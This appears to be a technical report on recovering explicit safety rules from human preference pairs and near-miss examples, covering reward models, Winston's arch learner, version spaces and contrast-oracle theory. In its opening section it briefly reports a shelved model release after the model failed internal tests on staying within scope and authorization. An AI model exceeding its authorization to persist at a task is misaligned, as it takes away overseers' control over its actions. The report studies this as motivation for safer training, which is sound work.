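# Learning explicit safety constraints from contrastive examples in human preference data

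## Constraints, preference pairs and near misses

Learning constraints from contrastive examples means comparing very similar behaviours, some acceptable and some not, to work out which features a behaviour must have and which it must lack. The output is an explicit rule, in words or formal code. Researchers have studied the problem since 1970. It has become interesting again because AI developers now hold large stores of human preference data, records in which a person saw two responses from a system and marked one as better. Those people presumably had reasons for their choices. If a program could recover the reasons that amount to rules, developers could read, debate and correct them. Developers cannot do this with the numerical weights in which training ordinarily stores the same judgements.

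### Constraints and preferences

A constraint is a condition that every acceptable behaviour must meet, whatever its other merits. It may specify a required feature or a forbidden one. Preferences, by contrast, can be traded off against each other. Someone who likes both short answers and thorough ones will accept a longer answer if it adds enough substance. A constraint allows no such trade-off, so a receptionist who politely discloses patient records still violates a clinic's rule against disclosing them.

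The constrained Markov decision process is a standard way to formalise a safety constraint, and *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) applies it to systems that work in text. The system should maximise its expected reward (here, a score for helpfulness) while keeping its expected cost, a separate score for unsafe behaviour, at or below a limit H. Extra reward does not raise H. Because the limit applies to an average, any H above zero allows occasional violations, and the formula comes close to an absolute rule only when H is zero.

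In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert argues that the field has treated costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although they are different kinds of thing. Costs come from control engineering, where they are physical and measurable and often have clear bounds. Rewards come from psychology, and reinforcement learning adopted them as a convenient signal to maximise. Preferences belong to people, shift with context, and may not fit on a single scale. Lambert blames this conflation for many of the biases in preference data and in the models that developers train on it. He argues from intellectual history rather than experiment, but developers who want constraints do face a practical difficulty, because they mostly have to learn them from preferences rather than costs.

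The question matters now because AI systems increasingly carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (Sriram, Basil and Bueno Rebolledo, Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" in internal tests. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task hits friction. In this report's terms, staying within scope is a constraint and persistence is a preference, so a system that violates the constraint to satisfy the preference has made a mistake. Jain's remarks do not explain how training produced the behaviour, so the case shows why the problem matters but is not evidence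 for any particular remedy. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers collect such pairs because, as Lambert points out, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they could not yet write the better one themselves.

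Annotators, the people who judge the responses, typically see the prompt or the whole conversation with both responses side by side. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic used an eight-point scale for its early Claude models, with no middle option, so annotators had to lean one way. Research demonstrations have recorded only a thumbs up or down on a single response, without a comparison. Almost everyone who trains on comparisons then reduces each judgement to a chosen and a rejected response. This usually discards the strength of the judgement, and the reason for it was never recorded.

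Some researchers ask for the reason behind a preference. Lambert lists written critiques as an alternative to preference pairs without explanations, along with labels on individual words or spans of text, and says that such feedback is harder to collect and is not used extensively.

In many cases, written rules also existed before the labelling began. The buyer and the vendor of preference data agree on detailed instructions for annotators, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI released a rare public example for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, with pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Recovering rules from the data can still be useful, because annotators may follow their own values instead of their instructions, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the company can check whether the trained model reflects the specification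 that the annotators received. A rule recovered from the labels could at least be compared with the instructions.

### From comparisons to scores

To train on preference pairs, developers need a link between a comparison of two responses and a score for each one. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response rises with the difference between the two responses' scores:

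$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]}}$$

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two responses, and r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x. The right-hand side applies the logistic function, often written σ, to the difference in scores, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the probability, unchanged, so no particular score marks the point at which a response becomes unacceptable.

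A reward model is trained on preference pairs to score or compare responses. It is usually a neural network that computes r. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Developers then train the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

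This procedure requires no list of features and no rule. A single number represents honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with any influence the interface and the framing of the question had on the annotator. The theoretical justification for using one number is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Lambert thinks essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift while they label and are affected by framing, and with complicated responses people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

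### A running example

A parent asks an assistant how much painkiller a child may take. Six yes/no features describe each response: whether it states the daily maximum (M), gives the adult dose (D), asks the child's weight, is long (say, over 100 words), uses bullet points, and apologises. The rule to learn is "M required, D forbidden". Parents repeat doses, so a response needs the daily maximum to guard against an overdose. If it includes the adult dose, somebody may give that dose to the child. The other four features don't affect whether a response is acceptable, though annotators may well like or dislike them. The six features allow 64 combinations, of which 16 satisfy the rule.

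The example is deliberately crude. A real rule would also require the figures to be correct. X and Y stand in for the figures below because their values don't matter here.

| Response | M | D | Asks weight | Long | Bullets | Apologises | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How much does she weigh? The packet lists a dose for each weight. Do not give her more than X mg in 24 hours." | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | acceptable |
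| "How much does she weigh? The packet lists a dose for each weight." | **no** | no | yes | no | no | no | unacceptable |
| "How much does she weigh? The packet lists a dose for each weight. Do not give her more than X mg in 24 hours. The usual dose for an adult is Y mg." | yes | **yes** | yes | no | no | no | unacceptable |

The two unacceptable responses are near misses, which are negative examples that differ from a positive one in very few features, ideally one. The term comes from Patrick Winston, whose 1970 program learned what an arch is partly from block structures that were almost arches. Dropping the daily maximum made an acceptable response unacceptable, so M seems to be required. Adding the adult dose had the same effect, so D seems to be forbidden.

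Both responses are also contrastive examples, which somebody supplies together because they are similar but have opposite labels. A near miss need not be a contrastive example, because the term describes how little separates two examples, not why the learner received them together. For instance, a response in a large dataset can happen to be a near miss to another one although nobody picked it for the contrast.

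The same six features show how a score differs from a rule. Suppose that a reward model has learned to add 2 points for M, subtract 2 for D, add 1.5 for asking the child's weight and add 1 for bullet points. A bulleted response that asks the weight, states the maximum and also gives the adult dose scores 2.5. A single sentence stating only the daily maximum scores 2. The first response breaks the rule but has a predicted 62 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Real reward models are not simple sums, and one could in principle learn a penalty for D too large for anything to offset. But it would have to learn that from the pairs, because the formula treats D like any other feature.

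### Confounds

Few preference pairs are as clean as the rows of that table. Suppose an annotator compares the acceptable response with a long, bulleted reply that opens with an apology and never mentions a daily maximum, and rejects the second. Both responses ask the child's weight, but they differ in four features. The annotator rejected the reply because it lacked the maximum, yet "no long answers", "no bullet points" and "no apologies" fit this pair equally well. Length, bullets and the apology are confounds, which are features that differ along with the one that caused the label, so that either could explain it.

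Confounds occur in examples that people build by hand to teach a constraint. Chua and colleagues illustrate their method with two replies to a question about the capital of France. The desirable reply gives Paris, while the undesirable one gives Berlin and then calls the user an idiot. From this pair alone, a learner could conclude that the constraint forbids false answers, insults, or both, or that it forbids insults only when the answer is also wrong. The method uses whole sets of desirable and undesirable demonstrations, so other examples could separate the error from the insult.

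Automatic construction reduces the problem but doesn't fully remove it. Lambert describes a recipe in which a developer prompts a model twice, once with an added instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, and prefers the response that obeys. A few lines of code can check for capitals, so no annotator is needed. In his sample pair, about the ocean, the lowercase response also opens with one sentence where the other uses two. The developer knows that capitalization decided the label, but a learner that saw only this pair might attribute the label to punctuation.

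Nobody controls for tone, formality or length in ordinary preference data. Chua and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, warn that reward models trained on limited human annotations can reward these features instead of what the annotators cared about.

### From pair to rule

The inference from a pair to a constraint has four steps:

1. Find the differences between the acceptable response and the unacceptable one.
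2. Decide which difference caused the label.
3. State the rule, as a required or a forbidden feature.
4. Check the rule on new cases.

The second step looks trivial for the first near miss in the table because only M changed. For the long, apologetic reply, that step takes most of the effort, and one pair does not contain enough information to complete it.

The fourth step is necessary even for the near miss. M is the only one of the six listed features that changed, but the texts also differ in ways the list leaves out. The acceptable response contains a figure in milligrams and the first near miss contains none, so "must contain a figure" explains the label as well as "must state the daily maximum" does. The second near miss contains two figures and does not help decide between them. Adding the sentence "Each tablet contains Z mg." to the first near miss creates a case that can, because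 the response then has a figure but still no daily maximum or adult dose. If annotators find it unacceptable, having a figure is not enough. If they accept it, the daily maximum was never required, and the learner has to return to the second step.

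## How Winston's program learned required and forbidden features

Winston described his program in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). A teacher showed the program a few scenes of toy blocks and told it whether each was an example of a concept such as an arch. The program built up a description that required some relations between blocks and forbade others.

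In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) presented Winston's program as an alternative to learning by adjusting numerical weights. They objected that each weight depends so heavily on the other factors that no single number means anything by itself, which leaves other parts of a system with nothing to reason about or revise. They also suspected that no method of small local adjustments could train networks with several layers, and they were badly wrong about that. But their objection that individual weights are hard to interpret applies almost word for word to today's reward models.

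### Scenes as networks

The program turned each scene into a network. Nodes stood for blocks and for concepts such as "brick", and labelled arrows stood for relations such as "supports" or "touches". Because the network recorded only relative positions, two arches that looked different could have identical descriptions.

To compare a new scene with its current model, the program first used rules of thumb to match nodes that probably corresponded, such as the top block in each scene. It then built a third network with one node for each matched pair and attached a note to each node. The note was trivial if both top blocks were bricks, but if one was a wedge, it recorded that difference. This network had the same format as a scene description, so the program could compare two differences as easily as two scenes.

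The program had to give some differences more weight than others. Minsky and Papert say that support and contact ought to outrank colour, shape and left-right position in a world of building blocks, and that other activities might need a different ranking. The ranking partly determines which difference the program treats as the reason an example doesn't fit the concept.

### The arch sequence

The first scene shows two upright bricks holding up a third. The teacher calls it an arch, and the program stores the network under that name without yet marking any feature as required.

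In the second scene the two posts touch. The program already has networks for tables, towers and a few other structures, but the arch it has just stored is the closest match, so it tentatively calls the scene an arch. The teacher says that it isn't one. Contact between the posts is a relation that the model lacks, so the program adds what Minsky and Papert call a rejection pointer, which makes that contact a forbidden feature.

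The teacher also rejects the third scene, which lacks the support relations that the model has. The program then adds an enforcement pointer, which makes support a required feature. Two relations are missing, one for each post, and the program handles them together.

The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top, and the teacher accepts it. A positive example can only loosen the description. Winston's program loosens it to the smallest class already in its memory that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism". If the top had been a pyramid, the program would have used "object". With either class, it accepts some shapes that it hasn't been shown. Creating a new class called "brick or wedge" would have been more cautious.

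After four scenes, the program has learned that an arch is a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. Minsky and Papert concede that this is not quite what an adult means by the word, since it contains no idea of a passage or hole. They imagine a child who discovers the same four scenes by trying to build an interesting obstacle for a toy car. The car cannot get through when the posts touch or when they stand a millimetre apart, but the program would classify the second structure as an arch. Both "the posts must not touch" and "there must be room for the car" fit every label the program received.

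MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mega-R7. Near Misses, Arch Learning*, a recorded teaching session on the method, divides the program's updates into six kinds. Two kinds make the model stricter by requiring or forbidding a relation, and the program uses them only after a near miss. The other four loosen the model after a positive example by moving up a hierarchy of classes (brick to prism), adding a value to a list, widening a numerical range, or dropping a condition. The session's model of a lamp starts with a height of exactly 24 inches and a shade. An 11-inch lamp widens the range to 11–24 inches, and a lamp without a shade removes the condition on shades.

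A positive example may differ from the model in any number of ways, because the example shows that none of those differences matter. This version of the program can learn from a negative example only if it differs from the model in exactly one way. If there are two differences, either could be the reason the example is negative, so the program leaves the model unchanged.

### Version spaces

Winston's program keeps a single description and edits it. It does not record the other rules that would fit the same examples, so it cannot be used to determine how much the examples leave undecided. Tom Mitchell's version-space method, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, keeps track of all the rules that fit. *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (Haussler, 1989) defines the version space as the set of all rules of some permitted form that agree with every example so far.

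Take the painkiller example, and permit only conjunctions, which are lists of conditions joined by "and". Each of the six features can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible rules. Now suppose that the learner sees the acceptable response from the earlier table, which states the daily maximum and asks the child's weight but has none of the other four features. A rule that accepts this response cannot forbid the daily maximum, require an apology, or otherwise contradict what the response contains. Each feature is therefore either irrelevant or fixed at its observed value:

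$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 2^6 = 64$$

The next example is a near miss that differs from the first response only in lacking the daily maximum (M). A rule that accepts the first response can therefore reject the near miss only by requiring M. Half of the 64 rules do, so the other 32 are eliminated. The remaining rules differ on five features, but all of them require M, which is what Winston's enforcement pointer expressed.

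| Example | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| The original response | acceptable | 64 |
| The same without the daily maximum | unacceptable | 32 |
| The same with the adult dose added | unacceptable | 16 |
| A long, bulleted, apologetic response that states the maximum, omits the adult dose and does not ask the weight | acceptable | 1 |

The last row changes four features at once and the response is still acceptable, which rules out any condition on those four. The only rule left is the correct one, "M required, D forbidden".

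Listing every rule that still fits the examples soon becomes impractical, so Mitchell's method stores only the two boundaries of the version space. S holds the most specific rules that still fit, and G holds the most general. After the first response, S contains the rule with all six conditions and G contains the rule with none, which accepts anything. Each of the two near misses adds one condition to G. The final response removes four conditions from S. S and G then hold the same rule, so learning is complete.

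Acceptable responses can only show that a condition is unnecessary, so the learner needs near misses for evidence that a condition is required. On their own, the acceptable responses in the first and last rows leave four possible rules, including the one that accepts anything. A learner that always chose the strictest of these would happen to pick the right one here, but if both responses had asked the child's weight, it would have required that question too.

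Keeping both edges also lets a program recognise cases that it cannot decide. Suppose the learner has seen only the first three rows and is given a long response that is otherwise like the first one. The 16 surviving rules split evenly on whether to accept it, so the learner should ask somebody. Winston's program would probably accept it, because nothing has marked length as compulsory. Bundy (1981), in *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program*, documents a reconstruction of Winston's program that handles this better. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on each relation, treats anything between them as "grey", and uses the teacher's label for a grey case to move one of the bounds, stopping when they coincide.

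### What the program depended on

Winston's program relied on a teacher to arrange its examples. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) point out in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* that the teacher had to label the near misses and know how the program represented concepts internally. The second requirement is harder to meet because a near miss has to be close in the program's network, and a picture that looks only slightly different to a person may differ there in several relations.

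The teacher also had to present the examples in the right order. Minsky and Papert admit that a bad order could send the program irreparably off track, and the lamp session shows how. After an incandescent lamp and a fluorescent one, the program generalizes to "light source", which also includes sodium lamps. If a sodium lamp is then unacceptable, the program cannot return to a narrower category, because it has kept no record of the earlier lamps. It can only add a ban on sodium. For the same reason, it cannot return to a negative example that it discarded for having two differences, even if a later example would have settled which difference mattered. A version space doesn't have this problem, because the rules consistent with a set of examples are the same in any order, though they still depend on which examples the teacher gives.

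Unlike Winston's teacher, preference annotators compare whatever two responses the developer gives them, usually without knowing what the learner has already learned or what would help it next.

Winston included support and contact in his program's vocabulary from the start, so it never had to discover that such relations matter. Likewise, the 64 rules for the painkiller response are all the rules that six chosen features can express, and "must contain a figure in milligrams" is not among them. If that were the annotators' real rule, the table could still shrink to a single rule, and that rule would be wrong. A version space with one rule left shows only that the learner can express no other rule that fits the examples, which is much weaker than showing that the rule is correct.

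Wrong labels do more damage. If an annotator carelessly accepts the response without the daily maximum, that label eliminates every rule that requires M, including the true one, and no later example can restore it. A correct label for a similar response may then eliminate all the remaining rules. Winston's program handles errors no better. The teaching session describes it as very fragile to inconsistent data, and Bundy warns users of the reconstruction that, given contradictory evidence, it will report the contradiction, try to undo an earlier choice and then "collapse in a heap". This is tolerable with four hand-drawn arches, but thousands of human judgements are unlikely to be free of mistakes.

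Finally, the program assumed that the rule was a single conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and". Suppose a seventh feature records whether a response refers the parent to a pharmacist, and annotators accept responses that either state the maximum or make this referral. After seeing one acceptable response that states the maximum without the referral and another that makes the referral without the maximum, the learner treats both features as irrelevant and accepts responses that do neither. Giving it one of those as a negative example produces a contradiction, because a conjunction cannot express the "or".

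### Programs that find their own near misses

Forty years after Winston's thesis, a group at Northwestern University removed two of these limits. The first version of their program appears in McLure, Friedman and Forbus's *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (2010). The program still needs labelled examples, but nobody has to pair them. When a new example arrives, it searches its memory for the most similar examples with a different label. If one is similar enough, the program treats the pair as a near miss.

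It then aligns the two descriptions and turns their differences into hypotheses. A feature found only in the positive example might be necessary, so it becomes an inclusion hypothesis, while a feature found only in the negative example might be what disqualifies that example, so it becomes an exclusion hypothesis. These correspond to Winston's required and forbidden features, but the program treats them as provisional.

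The provisional status matters because pairs found in memory seldom differ in only one respect. In the group's illustration, an arch with a wedge on top is compared with a non-arch that has a block on top and posts that touch. Winston's program, at least as MIT now teaches it, would learn nothing from this pair. The Northwestern program treats every difference as relevant, so it requires a wedge on top and rules out any structure that has both a block on top and touching posts. The wedge requirement is false, and the program deletes it after merging this arch with another whose top is a block, because it drops any requirement that the merged description fails to meet. The remaining conditions are that the top must rest on and touch a post and that the posts must not touch each other, which is close to what Winston's program learned from its carefully chosen scenes.

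The researchers tested the program on 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and the bones of arms and legs. Sixteen of the sketches were deliberate fakes, such as false arches. They trained the program on 33 sketches and tested it on the other 11, rotating until they had tested every sketch. The program classified 79 per cent of the sketches correctly using similarity alone and 86 per cent with near-miss analysis, a net gain of three sketches. False positives fell from eight to two, but false negatives rose from one to four because some of the hypotheses were too strict and no later example had corrected them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A safety rule that wrongly rejects a few acceptable responses may well be preferable to one that lets bad ones through, but too many wrong rejections make an assistant useless.

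Their later system, ALIGN, described in the 2015 paper, works on the same principle. It gives more weight to hypotheses that have survived merging with more examples. It also sorts a concept's positive examples into clusters, each with its own conditions. Like the 2010 version, it can therefore learn concepts that can be satisfied in different ways, such as a bridge that may be either a suspension bridge or a beam bridge.

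ALIGN's developers tested it on a nearly identical set of 44 sketches and on 60 regions that they had circled on the map of a strategy game, ten each of isthmuses, peninsulas, straits, bays, archipelagos and islands. On the sketches, the version without near misses got 55 per cent right, and the full system showed a 7 per cent improvement. The 55 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier 79 because the comparison programs in the two papers classify in different ways. On the map, the scores were 62 per cent without near misses and 77 per cent with them. Both differences were statistically significant. The map scores are the highest across a range of settings for how similar two examples must be before the program compares them, so they probably overstate how well both versions perform.

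That setting mattered a good deal. When it was too low, the program compared distant pairs and generated many hypotheses from incidental differences. When it was too high, positive examples stayed in small separate clusters, and the program had little to prune bad hypotheses with. McLure and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in between.

ALIGN does not quite learn constraints in this report's sense, however. It assumes that every example belongs to one of its known categories or to the pool of fakes. If the conditions block every label it retrieves in three attempts, it picks the label whose conditions are best satisfied overall, so a violated condition then only counts against a label without ruling it out. The sketches also came with a large ready-made vocabulary of spatial relations, so ALIGN still depended on having the right features.

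Barnwell (2018), in *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, a master's thesis that Winston supervised, applied near-miss learning to sentences instead of blocks. Barnwell taught a program the idea of revenge in four sentences. Three were positive examples with different people in the roles, from which the program inferred that anyone could fill them. The fourth was a near miss in which the second person harms the first *accidentally*, and the program learned to reject such cases. Barnwell chose every sentence and defends this by arguing that people also learn from attentive teachers. The demonstration covers only one concept, but it shows that a near miss in plain English can teach a forbidden feature if a program can parse the sentences into a form it can compare.

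### The difficulty of rules about several objects

Even a patient teacher with perfect labels cannot remove one remaining obstacle, which is computational. The painkiller example treats a response as one object with a list of features. For data like this, Haussler notes, S never holds more than one rule. A learner can find that rule from the positive examples alone and then check it against the negatives. (G can still become enormous.)

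Arches are different, because a scene contains several objects and a rule has to specify which conditions apply to the same one. Haussler proved that merely deciding whether any conjunctive rule fits the examples is NP-complete, even when every scene has just two objects, each with some yes/no attributes and no relations between them, and rules have the form "some object is red and striped". No known method solves such problems in a time that stays manageable in the worst case as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

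The trouble comes from matching, because each positive scene contains two objects and either might be the one that satisfied the rule. With 20 positive scenes, there are over a million ways to choose one object from each. Haussler also built a case in which 40 attributes and 42 examples leave 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rules in the version space, none more general than any other. S and G then each contain all of these rules, so storing only these two boundary sets saves no space.

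Text can raise the same difficulty. "The response states a maximum" is a feature of the whole response, but "some sentence states a maximum and also gives the period it covers" is a rule about individual sentences, so a learner has to work out which sentence in each acceptable response satisfied it. A flat list of features avoids this search, but it cannot represent such rules unless someone adds them as features in advance.

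The worst case need not make learning impractical. VanLehn (1989) reports in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* that Sierra, a program that learned procedures from examples, often took 30 hours or more to update its version space with a few negative examples. A more compact encoding of the matches cut this to a minute or two, although the underlying search was still exponential.

Haussler showed that any rule that fits a large enough random sample will probably be accurate, so his result isn't about a shortage of data either. The hard part is finding such a rule. If the number of objects per scene is fixed, this difficulty goes away once the learner can ask whether everything a candidate rule accepts is acceptable. A teacher who knows the concept can answer that for toy blocks, but an annotator would have to consider every response the rule allows, including those no one has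 written yet.

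## How much a close pair can teach in principle

Winston and his successors showed that close pairs can teach a rule, but not how many pairs a learner needs or which rules are hard to teach this way. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) answers both questions mathematically for an idealised learner. A single pair is enough to identify some kinds of rule exactly, but for others that look only slightly different, close pairs teach the learner little or nothing more than ordinary labels do.

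### The contrast oracle

In each round, the learner picks an example x and asks for its label. An oracle, meaning an idealised source of correct answers, returns that label together with a second example x′ and its label. The oracle must choose x′ from a contrast set, which a fixed procedure determines from x and the true rule. If the set has several members, the oracle may return any of them, and the results are for the case where it returns the least helpful one. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) used an earlier model in which a teacher picked contrasts to speed up learning.

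Mansouri and colleagues study two contrast sets in detail. In the minimum-distance model, the set contains the examples closest to x that have the opposite label. For yes/no features, they measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of features on which two examples differ. In the proximity model, the learner also chooses a radius r, and the oracle returns any example with the opposite label within r of x, or reports that none exists. This model is less informative, but the learner can still find a closest example by binary search over r. With m yes/no features, the search multiplies the number of queries by at most about log₂ m.

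After each round, the learner updates its version space. A rule stays in it only by passing three tests:

1. It gives x the label that the oracle gave.
2. It gives x′ the label that the oracle gave.
3. If it were the true rule, the oracle could have returned x′.

The version spaces of the 1980s used only the first two. The third requires the learner to know how the oracle chooses, and it accounts for many of the large gains below. If x′ is the closest example to x with the opposite label, the learner can infer that every example closer to x has the same label as x.

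The assumption comes from program synthesis, where one program proposes code and another checks it against a specification, returning a counterexample if it fails. The same engineers write both programs, so they can design the proposer to exploit a checker that always returns, for example, the smallest counterexample. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, proved that smallest counterexamples do not enlarge the range of problems this procedure can solve. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) explains that a learner who receives arbitrary counterexamples can find the smallest one by making more queries. In that setting, minimal contrasts such as these can save queries but cannot make an unlearnable rule learnable.

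The results also mean little unless the contrast set is a natural one. If the learner and oracle could agree on any set and had an infinite list of examples, they could assign each rule its own example, and the oracle could identify the rule by returning that example. The learner would then be decoding a message rather than learning from the difference between x and x′.

### Rules that one or two pairs can identify

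The simplest case is a threshold. Suppose a response is acceptable if its reading difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most some unknown θ. A learner with labels alone can halve the range of possible values with each query, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε) queries to locate θ to within ε, or about ten for an accuracy of one in a thousand. In the minimum-distance model, the learner needs only one query, because the opposite label begins at θ and the oracle therefore returns θ for any point the learner asks about. (On a continuous scale there may be no closest point with the opposite label, in which case the oracle returns the point that such examples approach.) In the proximity model, the learner still needs on the order of log(1/ε) queries.

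A rule may also set a lower and an upper limit on each of k measurements, so that the acceptable responses form a k-dimensional rectangle. Learning the rule requires on the order of k log(1/ε) queries with labels alone, but only two with the closest contrast, where distance is the sum of the changes in the separate measurements. The learner first asks about the point where every measurement is 0. The closest acceptable point is the corner with all k lower limits, because each measurement must rise to its lower limit and any further rise adds distance. Asking about the point where every measurement is 1 gives the upper limits in the same way.

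Conjunctions are closer to the constraints in this report. The painkiller example has six features, so if we assume for now that a rule can only require features, there are 2⁶ = 64 candidate rules. In this example, the true rule requires both the daily maximum (M) and a question about the child's weight (W). The learner asks about a response with none of the six features. The oracle labels it unacceptable and returns the closest acceptable response, which has only M and W.

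The two labels leave three candidates, "M", "W" and "M and W", because each rejects the empty response and accepts the other one. The third test rules out "M", because a response with M alone would then have been acceptable and closer, and the oracle would have returned it instead. The same argument rules out "W", leaving only the true rule. This reasoning works for any number of features, so one query is enough, while a learner with labels alone needs m queries in the worst case. The proximity model needs on the order of log m.

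If rules can also forbid features, the learner needs a second query, about a response that has all the features. The oracle adds the required features to the empty response and removes the forbidden ones from the full response. For the original rule, "M required, D forbidden", it adds M to the empty response and removes the adult dose, D, from the full one.

With labels alone, learning a rule from this larger class can take at least 2ᵐ − 1 queries, or 63 for six features. A rule that fixes all six features accepts only one of the 64 combinations, and an unlucky learner tries nearly all the others first. Most of the reduction from 63 queries to two comes from having any acceptable response, whether or not it belongs to a close pair. The learner can then change that response's features one at a time and identify the rule with six more labels.

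Contrast can also help with "or" rules, which the conjunction-only learners of the last section could not learn. Mansouri and colleagues prove that two queries are still enough when the learner does not know in advance whether the conditions are joined by "and" or by "or". For the earlier rule "state the maximum or refer the parent to a pharmacist", the closest acceptable response to the empty one has a single feature, say M (stating the maximum). This is consistent with the rule "M required". But the full response is also acceptable, and the closest unacceptable response to it lacks both M and the referral. If M were required, removing M alone would have made the response unacceptable, so the learner can rule out "and".

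The same geometry applies to scoring rules that add up weighted features and accept any total above a cut-off. The accepted points form a half-space, a region with a flat boundary. The shortest line from a point to that boundary meets it at a right angle, so the difference between an example and its closest contrast is proportional to the feature weights. *XAudit* (2022) uses this to show that an auditor needs only one query to test whether such a classifier is sensitive to a particular feature. Learning the whole classifier from labels would take on the order of d log(1/ε) queries for d features.

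### Rules for which close pairs add little or nothing

Suppose we add a seventh feature to the six, a heading that presents the response as an example of what not to say. This heading reverses the verdict, so a response that breaks the rule is fine under it and one that follows the rule is not. Whatever response the learner asks about, the oracle can return the same response with the heading added or removed. That pair is a perfect near miss, but the learner already knew that the heading reverses verdicts, so it is back to needing six queries for rules that only require features. Mansouri and colleagues concede that this class of rules is somewhat unnatural, but they show that an extra feature of this kind can make contrast useless for any class of rules over yes/no features.

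Contrastive examples can be of little help in learning parity rules, though few safety rules have this form. A parity rule accepts an example if an odd number of certain features are present, so changing any one of those features reverses the label. If the oracle supplying the contrastive examples always changes the same feature, the learner gets no information about the others. It then needs at least m − 1 queries for m candidate features, compared with m without contrast.

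Many safety rules do have exceptions, and these are a more serious problem. Consider a rule over twelve features:

1. If the response is addressed to a verified clinician, accept it.
2. Otherwise, if it gives the adult dose, reject it.
3. Otherwise, accept it only if it meets certain unknown conditions on the other ten features.

The rule forbids the adult dose unless the reader is a clinician, and responses to anyone else must also meet some further conditions. Logicians call such a rule a decision list, because the first line that applies decides the verdict. Its verdicts alternate twice, from accept to reject and back to accept, whereas conjunctions and "or" rules alternate at most once.

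Suppose the learner has already identified the first two lines and only the ten-feature part remains. It queries a response that is not for a clinician and does not give the adult dose. If the response is unacceptable, the oracle can return the same text addressed to a clinician. If it is acceptable, the oracle can return the same text with the adult dose added. Both answers are correct and differ from the query in only one feature, but neither gives any information about the ten features. Each query therefore gives the learner only the label for one combination of those features. If the hidden conditions fix all ten, only one of the 1,024 combinations is acceptable, and finding it can take 1,023 queries. Mansouri and colleagues prove the general bound that, under Hamming distance, learning decision lists with two alternations over m features requires at least 2^(m−2) − 1 queries.

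This worst case does not depend much on an unhelpful oracle. Of the 1,023 unacceptable combinations in the example, only ten are a single change away from the acceptable one. For all the others, readdressing the text to a clinician is the only closest contrast, so even a helpful oracle would have to return it. The bound does depend on the learner starting without an ordinary acceptable response. With one, the learner could vary the ten features separately and work out the conditions from ten labels. Preference datasets presumably contain many acceptable responses, so the exponential figure probably overstates how many examples a learner would need in practice. A more realistic worry is that the closest contrasts will keep showing the same well-known exception.

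| Kind of rule | Queries with labels alone, six features | Queries with the closest contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Required features only | 6 | 1 |
| Required and forbidden features | at least 63 | 2 |
| Required features, plus a seventh feature that reverses the label | 6 | 6 |
| Parity | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| Decision list with two alternations | at least 63 | at least 15 |

A learner can avoid the trap if it can restrict the oracle's search. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) studies attackers who copy a commercial model by requesting the closest input that would change its decision. Its algorithm requests the closest such input within a chosen region, splits the region where the two inputs differ, and repeats the process on each part until no contrast remains. It recovers decision trees exactly, including decision lists, which are a simple kind of decision tree. In the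 example, the learner would exclude clinicians and adult doses from the search, leaving a conjunction over ten features, which takes two queries. Models with many separate regions still take many queries. A chessboard pattern, for instance, requires at least one per square.

### The choice of distance

The results above depend on what counts as close. If every pair of different examples is equally far apart, the oracle may return any example with the opposite label. Mansouri and colleagues show that this is the least useful distance possible. The number of queries a learner needs is then within two of the number it would need if it received one acceptable and one unacceptable example at the start and then asked for plain labels.

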